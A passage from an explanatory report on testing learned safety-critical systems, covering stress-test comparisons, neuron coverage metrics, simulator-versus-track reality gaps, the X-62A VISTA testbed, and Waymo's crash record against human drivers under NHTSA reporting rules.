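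situations for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose the old version fails in 20 of every 100,000 situations, the new one in 16, and both in 15. Then *b* is 5 and *c* is 1 per 100,000, and the test needs about 300,000 situations. With separate random situations for each version, the shared failures no longer cancel, and each version needs about 1.8 million runs.

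Lee and colleagues built a search on the same principle. It runs two simulators with the same seeds and rewards runs in which one system fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. For each system, they searched from 2,700 starting positions for runs in which it alone failed, and kept the ten best runs from each position. The search found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 starting positions, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22. Runs from the same position resemble each other, so the number of positions is more informative than the number of near-collisions. If the search were equally likely to defeat either system, a split of positions at least this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty.

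The random simulations are better evidence that ACAS X is safer. In three sets of encounters, it reduced the probability of a near-collision by about 17, 20 and 54 percent. The size of an improvement therefore depends a lot on the mix of situations, even when both systems are tested on the same ones.

### Covering the operational domain

Searches and random samples can both leave parts of the operational domain untested. A factorial design tests every combination of chosen conditions. Four conditions at three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. This design can detect interactions, where conditions are worse together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians on dry days, 2 percent on rainy days, 3 percent on dry nights and 12 percent on rainy nights. Someone who varied one condition at a time would expect about 4 percent on rainy nights. Measuring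 the 12 percent miss rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 450 runs, so testing all 81 combinations with that many runs each would take about 36,000.

Combinatorial designs need fewer runs because they cover only every pair of levels. Nine runs are enough for the same four conditions:

| Run | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | standing | 30 km/h |
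| 2 | day | rain | walking | 50 km/h |
| 3 | day | snow | running | 70 km/h |
| 4 | low sun | dry | walking | 70 km/h |
| 5 | low sun | rain | running | 30 km/h |
| 6 | low sun | snow | standing | 50 km/h |
| 7 | night | dry | running | 50 km/h |
| 8 | night | rain | standing | 70 km/h |
| 9 | night | snow | walking | 30 km/h |

The runs include every pair of night, rain and running, but none has all three. Covering every combination of three conditions with three levels each takes 27 runs. Covering only pairs saves more runs as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 runs cover every pair.

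These designs suit hand-written software, where a fault often affects every input with a certain combination of properties. A network can detect one person on a rainy night and miss another because of the coat they are wearing, so a single run per pair is weak evidence for a learned component, and each combination needs many different scenes. Engineers must also choose the conditions. According to the National Academies, they still lack tools for generating scenarios and planning experiments.

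### Neuron coverage

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Unlike code coverage, it varies between test sets. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 58, 76 and 84 percent of the units in three networks. Researchers hoped that inputs that activate new units would also reveal new faults.

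Several experiments cast doubt on coverage as a measure of test quality. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes one in which 25 slightly altered digits were enough for full coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different subsets of test images with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that tests designed to raise coverage find fewer defects than attacks that follow the network's gradients. But retraining on the attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage tests had found, so the two methods seem to find different problems.

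Defenders of coverage reply that the early measures were too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called NLC, which replaces thresholds with the variances and covariances of the units' outputs. For a layer of *m* units it is

(1/*m*²) · Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|, summed over all pairs of units *i* and *j*

and the total is the sum over all layers. They argued that a network's units work together and have continuous outputs, which a count of activated units ignores. In their experiments, NLC ranked sets of test images by quality better than older measures did.

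Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC measures coverage at all. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so extra tests can lower the score. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the two smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last, because they are then discarded. On real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

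Kim and colleagues also dispute the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used as the correct answers. One ranking assumed that images that fool the network must have higher coverage than ordinary test images. But a set of only extreme cases can reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested. Kim and colleagues don't raise this objection to the experiment in which NLC guided the generation of new tests. Guiding test generation is probably the best use for neuron coverage, since a new activation pattern may help testers decide where to look next. A high coverage score is poor evidence of safety, and Zheng and colleagues likewise consider neural coverage limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

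### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can draft test scenarios from a traffic rule or a description of a crash. Zheng and colleagues propose that the model write these scenarios in a restricted language with precise meanings, so that a checker could reject one in which two cars start in the same place or one that never tests the intended requirement. Failures found in simulation would then help engineers correct their specifications. The value of these proposals depends on how many failures the scenarios reveal that a conventional search would miss.

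Even good generated scenarios don't provide a failure rate. If a car fails in 50 of 1,000 scenarios, the 5 percent depends on which scenarios the model tends to write. Children chasing balls may appear far more often in them than on real roads, and badly parked trailers may appear far less often. Testers can still use a surprising scenario as the starting point for a search. If they can estimate how often it occurs, they can also add it to an importance-sampling scheme that would never have sampled it otherwise.

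The National Academies suggest that generative models can also help produce training data. If the same model generates both the training and test scenes, whatever it leaves out will be missing from both, so the test cannot reveal the gap.

### Repeatability, tuning and unreported searches

Some simulators give different results when testers repeat a run with the same settings, for example because parallel processes finish in a different order or because small rounding differences grow over time. Adaptive stress testing depends on exact replay, so in such a simulator the algorithm can attribute a crash to a seed that did not cause it. If 0.5 percent of results change from one run to the next, running the same version twice on 10,000 situations will produce about 50 differences. Developers should therefore run the old version twice before they attribute differences to a new one. They should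 also repeat each failure several times, because a situation that causes a crash in three runs out of ten is dangerous even if the first repeat does not crash.

A second problem arises when developers judge a system on the same scenarios they used to tune it. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 1 percent, and the developers try each on the same 1,000 scenarios. Each version should fail about ten times, but by luck the best of the 20 will probably fail only about five times. If the developers report that version's score, they will claim about half the true failure rate. They can avoid this by using fresh scenarios for the final test, which is easy with a random generator but takes a lot of work if experts have to write the scenarios by hand.

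Selective reporting can distort the results of searches as well. A company can make a system look safer than it is by running ten searches and reporting only the one that found nothing, and a researcher can overstate how well a method works by publishing only successful searches. Fixing the search budget in advance and reporting every search would prevent both. Testers can also plant known faults and measure how many a search finds. If it finds 70 percent of them, and real faults are equally hard to find, a tester who thought a fault was 50 percent likely should lower that estimate to 23 percent after a search finds nothing. Some tools in the verification competition found few or none of the planted counterexamples, which is a reason for caution about empty searches.

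## Test sites, and whether simulated results hold there

A simulator can produce failures that would never happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time. It can also miss real failures, which can lead engineers to release a dangerous system. Researchers can measure both kinds of error by running the same tests in a simulator and at a test site.

### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests with tests of a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a virtual copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs, and ran the same driving software, Apollo, in the simulator and in the car. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets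 off, how far the pedestrian gets before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulations, of which about 2 percent were unsafe. They used a plot of the results to choose seven cases to repeat on a test track, with a dummy on a motorised platform in place of the pedestrian.

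| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred on the track in 5 of 8 runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and simulated passes held in 14 of 15. If simulated and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 100. But with so few runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur could be anywhere from about 25 to 91 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the share of passes that hold could be as low as 68 percent.

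Choosing the cases in simulation saved a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do around 25 runs. If randomly chosen track runs also failed 2 percent of the time, the same crew would have needed about two days to see one failure.

Simulated and track distances agreed less well than the verdicts did. In one case the car came within 5.85 metres of the simulated pedestrian but within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track. Five track runs of another case gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because the crew started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator and simulated each test five more times. They measured the worst deviation between paths, in metres or seconds. It was between 5 and 11 between simulated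 and real paths, and between 1 and 4 between repeats of the same simulation.

A simulated guarantee could in principle hold on the track if the safety margin were larger than this deviation. None of the seven cases passed in simulation by more than 3.5 metres.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed the records to find out why the car failed. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo had not detected the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the planning software kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A planner works with positions and speeds, not images, which may be why so many failures recurred despite the imperfect simulated images.

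### Sensing, vehicle dynamics and other people

Small cars make such comparisons cheaper. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Andrea Stocco and colleagues used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track, together with a virtual copy of both. They tested three kinds of lane-keeping network while degrading the camera images with blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects. In 58 percent of 285 settings, the outcome was equally severe in both environments. It was worse on the real track in 27 percent and worse in simulation in 15 percent. The real car left the track at least briefly in 25 of the 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without a fault. Deliberate attacks on the images were weaker on the real car in 16 of 36 settings and never stronger, probably because noise in real images disrupts a finely tuned attack.

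Some of these disagreements had causes other than the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and real cars, and they drove only one lap per setting. If a car leaves the track on half its laps, one simulated lap and one real lap will disagree half the time even if the simulator is perfect.

The steering commands also had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two environments, although the cars followed different paths. Someone who compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

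Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated errors in sensing from errors in vehicle dynamics. They drove a similar small car around indoor tracks with obstacles, and replaced simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. In one set-up, the software drove the real car using simulated sensor data. In another, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting something or leaving the track.

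| Course and driving system | Simulator only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles in real data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, either system | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Hard course, camera and neural network | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Hard course, laser sensor and hand-written planner | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera and neural network | 0/3 | – | 3/3 | 3/3 |
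| Unfamiliar room, laser sensor and hand-written planner | 0/3 | – | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The simulator predicted too many failures on the hard course, where the camera network failed every simulated run but no real one, and too few in the unfamiliar room, where it failed every real run but no simulated one. Using a real car with simulated sensor data barely improved the match with real runs, but using real sensor data reproduced the number of failures in every case.

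Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the laser system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, and all eight real runs succeeded, which confirmed that the failures had come from sensing. The simulated dynamics were also wrong, with a left-turn radius 45 percent too small, but this inaccuracy changed few outcomes. Dynamics may well matter more for a car braking on a wet motorway than for a toy-sized car indoors.

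None of these experiments shows whether simulated people behave like real ones. The small cars avoided stationary obstacles, and Fremont and colleagues' dummy moved at 1 metre per second whatever the car did. In one unsafe run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A real person might have done that, or stepped back as the car crept forward, so an unresponsive dummy can make a car look more dangerous than it is. It can also make the car look safer than it is, because a real pedestrian may take the car's braking as a signal to cross. Measuring how real pedestrians differ from simulated ones requires recordings of people near automated cars. The traffic model that Feng and colleagues used reproduces recorded driving, but people may act differently around a car without a driver.

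### Simulators built from recordings

Sensing caused most of the errors in the small-car experiments, so more realistic images should help. Neural rendering produces them from recordings of real streets. Gaussian splatting, a common version, represents the street as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs, fits the blobs to photographs, and draws the street from nearby viewpoints.

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a Volkswagen on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A network steered from camera images while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The real car completed all three runs. With a conventional simulator's images, the same network failed all three after about a fifth of the route, and with neural rendering it completed all three. But two-thirds of its recorded positions in the rendered runs lay outside the driving corridor,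 by about half a metre on average, which is a lot on a street narrowed by parked cars. The experiment shows that neural rendering can remove false failures, but it does not show whether rendering reproduces real ones, because the real car never failed.

Other developers give a planner real and rendered images of the same scene and compare its plans, without letting them move the car. *RealEngine* (2025) reports a difference of about 1 percent between planning scores on real images and on its own rendered ones. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), however, RealEngine did worst of four simulators. A planner's average error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on DecoupleGS's images and 1.15 on RealEngine's. Both results may be correct, because the planners and scores differ. But each group found its own simulator close to reality, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

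These tests also avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is drawing views that no camera recorded once a car leaves the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that generates such views with a video model. The simulator ranked several driving policies in the same order as NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. This is indirect evidence that OmniDreams represents the real world faithfully, though the developers call it direct, because the comparison was with another simulator and not with real driving. Correct rankings also don't guarantee correct failure rates, since two simulators can agree on which policy is safest and both understate its crash rate tenfold.

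### Combining simulators with each other and with real tests

*Mind the Gap!* recommends using several simulators with different weaknesses. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), by Matteo Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, tries this with two driving simulators that model physics differently. For each type of road, they multiplied the failure probabilities from the two simulators to get a combined score. If a network fails 50 percent of the time in one simulator and 40 percent in the other, the score is 0.2. If it never fails in one of them, the score is 0. The combined score predicted failures better than either simulator alone.

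This is a sensible way to choose a few cases for an expensive track test, but it discards every failure that only one simulator reproduces, and the score does not estimate the real failure rate. The "real" failures in the experiment came from a third simulator, a virtual copy of the small car. Biagiola and colleagues justified this choice with the finding that the copy's steering angles match the real car's, although *Mind the Gap!* had found that their paths differ.

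Engineers can instead use real drives to correct the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with a set of real drives, simulate the same drives, and then simulate many others. Their estimate of average real performance is

real average + β · (simulated average on the other drives − simulated average on the same drives)

Suppose 100 real drives have an average clearance of 3.0 metres. The simulator gives an average of 3.4 metres for those drives and 3.2 metres for 10,000 others. The real drives were probably a little easier than usual, so with β = 1 we subtract the 0.2-metre difference and get a corrected estimate of 2.8 metres. A constant error in the simulator does not affect the result, provided both sets of drives come from the same distribution.

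With the best β and very many simulations, the number of real drives needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 19 percent of the original number. The savings are much smaller for rare failures. Suppose 1 percent of drives fail both in reality and in simulation, but only half of those failures coincide. Then ρ is about 0.49, and engineers still need about three-quarters of the real drives. Luo and colleagues say rare outcomes and known types of failure need separate tests.

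### When a simulator is credible

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the decision it supports. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was useful for choosing track tests, since running those tests would reveal its mistakes. But it would be a poor replacement for them, because one of the 15 track runs that had been safe in simulation came within 2 metres of the dummy.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this principle to medical devices in guidance from 2023. A manufacturer first states the question that the simulation should help to answer and the context of use, meaning what the simulation will cover and what other evidence there will be. The manufacturer then rates the risk by how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The evidence includes checks of the code, comparisons with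 laboratory or patient data, estimates of uncertainty, and an argument that the comparisons resemble the intended use.

For an infusion pump, a simulation that helps to choose bench tests would need much less supporting evidence than one that replaces a patient trial. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, not models learned from data, so it provides no method for assessing a neural renderer. Its central question, whether a model is credible enough for its intended use, still applies. A street reconstructed on a sunny morning may be credible for testing lane-keeping at that time of day but worthless for testing it in snow.

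### The X-62A VISTA

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, is the most ambitious shared testbed for learned controllers. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. A learned controller flies the X-62A with a safety pilot on board. Following the Simplex architecture, a "safety trip" system disconnects the controller if the aircraft exceeds set limits.

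Agents from the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, first fought simulated F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that they moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. The agents practised defensive manoeuvres first, then flew nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

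The safety trip made such frequent changes possible. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team can update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, and that live flights are critical for checking how the aircraft differs from the simulator. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told reporters that anyone who focuses on the dogfights "misses the point" (ExecutiveGov, 2024). He saw the dogfights as a problem to solve so that the school could start testing learned agents in the air.

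The Air Force therefore learned from the flights how to test agents, but learned little about how reliable any agent is. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the result would support only the claim that it fails on fewer than 13 percent of flights. Officials declined to say how often the agent beat the human pilot, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

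Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024, according to the Air Force News Service's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. The more important change came in April 2026, when an agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data, as did Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests of a real car. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

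A parallel series of tests tried another developer's agent and stricter safety rules, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School plans to add a radar and more computing power to the X-62, and hopes to open it to more government, academic and industry partners.

### Other shared facilities

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017. It paid research teams to develop proofs, run-time monitors and tests for systems with learned components, and companies supplied trial systems, such as Boeing's TaxiNet. The programme also supported Fremont and colleagues' experiment. A later programme, AI Quantified, investigates when mathematics can predict what an AI system will be able to do, so that developers need not measure every capability separately.

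Vehicle proving grounds are closed road networks. One of them, GoMentum, has 19 miles of road and 48 intersections, and developers have tested automated vehicles there since 2014. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of practitioners, found that such sites are widely used, though mostly for ordinary situations. Respondents had tested driving scenarios including lane changes (76 percent), rain (44 percent) and emergency braking (28 percent).

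The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities opened in 2023 and cover manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. They let companies, especially small ones, try products in realistic settings such as hospitals and farms.

| Facility | Who may use it | What testers measure | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A VISTA | The US military and its partners | Agents' behaviour in flight and at the safety limits | Flight counts and selected results |
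| DARPA's programmes | Teams that DARPA funds | How well new assurance methods work on trial systems | Many papers and software tools |
| Proving grounds such as GoMentum | Vehicle makers, software developers and researchers | Whatever the user chooses, such as clearance or braking | Mostly up to the user |
| EU facilities | Companies developing AI products | Performance in the intended setting, and readiness to meet EU rules | Mostly up to the company |

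### What shared testbeds should do

Researchers want different groups to be able to test on the same equipment and build on each other's results. Fremont and colleagues published their data, analysis code and a free virtual copy of the site, so others can repeat the simulated part of their work. Frequent changes to the system, like those between the X-62A's flights, also help this kind of research.

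Regulators need independent evidence. For that evidence to be independent, the software has to stay fixed, someone other than the developer has to choose the tests, and the testers have to report every failure. The developer should also not know the tests in advance.

The US planners of 2016 favoured a third view, that testbeds should produce standards. A test can become a standard only if different sites get the same result, and practical details make this difficult. Fremont and colleagues wanted the dummy to start moving when the car reached a certain distance, but the platform couldn't do this, so they redefined the scenario in terms of time. A facility can probably serve all three purposes, but only if it keeps research sessions separate from official tests.

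Track testing is slow, so track time is better spent on checking a simulator than on estimating failure rates directly. A crew like that of Fremont and colleagues would need about 120 days to complete the 2,995 runs without a failure that support a failure probability below 0.001. Some developers in the 2021 survey said that preparing scenarios on a proving ground often took two weeks to a month.

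Critics can also object that the test conditions were narrow. The part of GoMentum that Fremont and colleagues used is mostly flat, with fresh tarmac, clear markings and speeds below 30 miles per hour. They left out a group of simulated failures in which the pedestrian starts late, because these were hard to reproduce with the equipment.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the X-62A, and commercial users of a proving ground have their own reasons to withhold bad results. A facility could reduce this problem by publishing the number of tests and failures, and how it defines a failure, without revealing the design of the system being tested.

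Developers may also fit their designs to the test site, as some carmakers have done with crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US body, began crashing cars into a barrier that overlapped only the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the Institute tested. Driving software is even easier to tune to a known intersection, particularly when a virtual copy is available, so official tests should vary the layout.

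Crash tests also provide some of the best evidence that shared testing can be followed by greater safety. The Institute found that drivers of cars with its top rating in an older frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of the lowest-rated cars. That result concerns the strength of car bodies, which changes little after a car leaves the factory, whereas developers keep updating driving software.

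The experiments described here provide evidence only of intermediate benefits for learned components. Fremont and colleagues found faults in Apollo and traced their likely causes, and the X-62A team shortened the time between test flights. Neither result shows that a later product caused fewer accidents. Comparing tested and untested products would be misleading, because companies that volunteer for independent tests may be more careful anyway. A facility with more applicants than places could allocate some places by lottery, then compare the in-service safety records of the winners' and losers' products.

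## Safety records of systems in service

Safety records of systems in service are normally observational data, because the company decides where to launch and customers decide whether to use the product. The people in the comparison group may therefore differ from the system's users in ways that affect the outcome. A lottery for test places would make the comparison a true experiment. For vehicles, the calculation needs only the crashes and miles of the automated fleet and of human drivers. Most disputes are about whether the two pairs of figures measure the same thing.

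### Waymo's record

The largest record comes from Waymo's driverless taxis in the US. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), the newest peer-reviewed analysis, covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo applies the same methods to the whole record on its website.

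| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals here account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because that rate comes from billions of miles.

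Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to compare with some precision, but deaths are not. Waymo counts deaths under serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths alone. Its total mileage is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. The serious-injury result is based on three crashes, and that number could rise because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

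The reduction also varies a lot between types of crash.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 13, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

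### Matching the human drivers

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far. It also adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. If human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs, the county's rate is 2.8. But a taxi fleet that does 75 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5. Waymo's actual human rates also vary widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

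Crash rates also have to count the same unit. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crash, whereas national statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 automated-vehicle incidents per million miles with a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, which makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they would if both rates counted vehicles. The paper does warn that its incidents come from several jurisdictions but its miles only from California.

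### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where it drives, and adjusting for location removes much of the resulting bias, but not all. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data give only annual averages. None of its five areas gets much snow. The result therefore applies to surface streets in those areas, and is little evidence of how safe Waymo would be during winter in a city like Minneapolis.

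The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the point about old cars in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

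Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. This correction comes from national data and may be wrong for a particular city, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

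The effect of software changes is harder to assess, because Waymo pools the data from all its versions. Waymo reported the same 82 percent reduction in injury crashes when its record stood at about 170 million miles, so the rate was probably about the same over the next 100 million. But pooling can hide a bad version. At 4 million miles a week, a version that doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks would cause about five extra crashes and raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

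Many driverless cars are also empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passengers in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Crashes of human-driven cars are more likely to injure someone than driverless crashes are, and Jang attributes about 42 percent of that gap to empty cars. Waymo gives what seems a good reply, that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes.

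The last objection is that Waymo is judging its own safety. It publishes the list of crashes, with federal report numbers, and its mileage by area, so others can repeat the calculation. They still depend on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

### What outside researchers found

In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree on each answer. They judged that 22 percent of 736 crashes were, or might be, reportable.

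Of the crashes studied, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often, which is some evidence against the suspicion that they get hit because they brake abruptly.

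The results vary by city. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 percent in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because human drivers would have only about two crashes in the 555,000 miles that Waymo had driven there. In San Francisco, Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes, far more than the 35 percent above, but the two figures concern different outcomes and years. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area and did not adjust for where in it the cars drove. If Waymo kept mostly to the densest streets, that would make its cars look worse than they are. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

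Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Jang instead compares the share of crashes of each type with the share among human drivers' crashes, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. The companies' share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times that of human drivers, depending on the definitions, and their share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times that of human drivers. These figures can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than people do. A company with a bad record also has less reason to publish its mileage, so it would be a mistake to extend Waymo's results to the rest of the industry.

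### The federal reporting order

Both analyses depend on an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. It required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including any physical contact, however slight. Its main purpose was to find defects, and the data hold several traps for anyone who wants to calculate rates:

- Several companies could file reports on the same crash. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
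- Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 gives 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- Towing is a poor measure of damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because companies collect any car that can't resume driving by itself.
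- Companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, according to the coded contact points, the automated car had struck the other vehicle.
- Some companies reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse, as NHTSA acknowledges.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* changed the crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now report the most severe crashes within five days and others monthly, and usually only one company reports each crash, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A less severe crash of an automated vehicle must be reported only if the damage exceeds $1,000. The original order set no minimum for damage and applied regardless of who was at fault, according to AAMVA, the association of US motor vehicle administrators.

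The new threshold is closer to the one for police reports, which should make comparisons with human drivers easier, but it complicates comparisons over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but some of that fall may come from the new threshold. The mileage is also a rough extrapolation from Waymo's announcements, because the order still doesn't require companies to report miles. Teoh and colleagues want better national data on crashes and mileage, since reading every report by hand will become impossible as the fleets grow.

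### A sepsis model that disappointed

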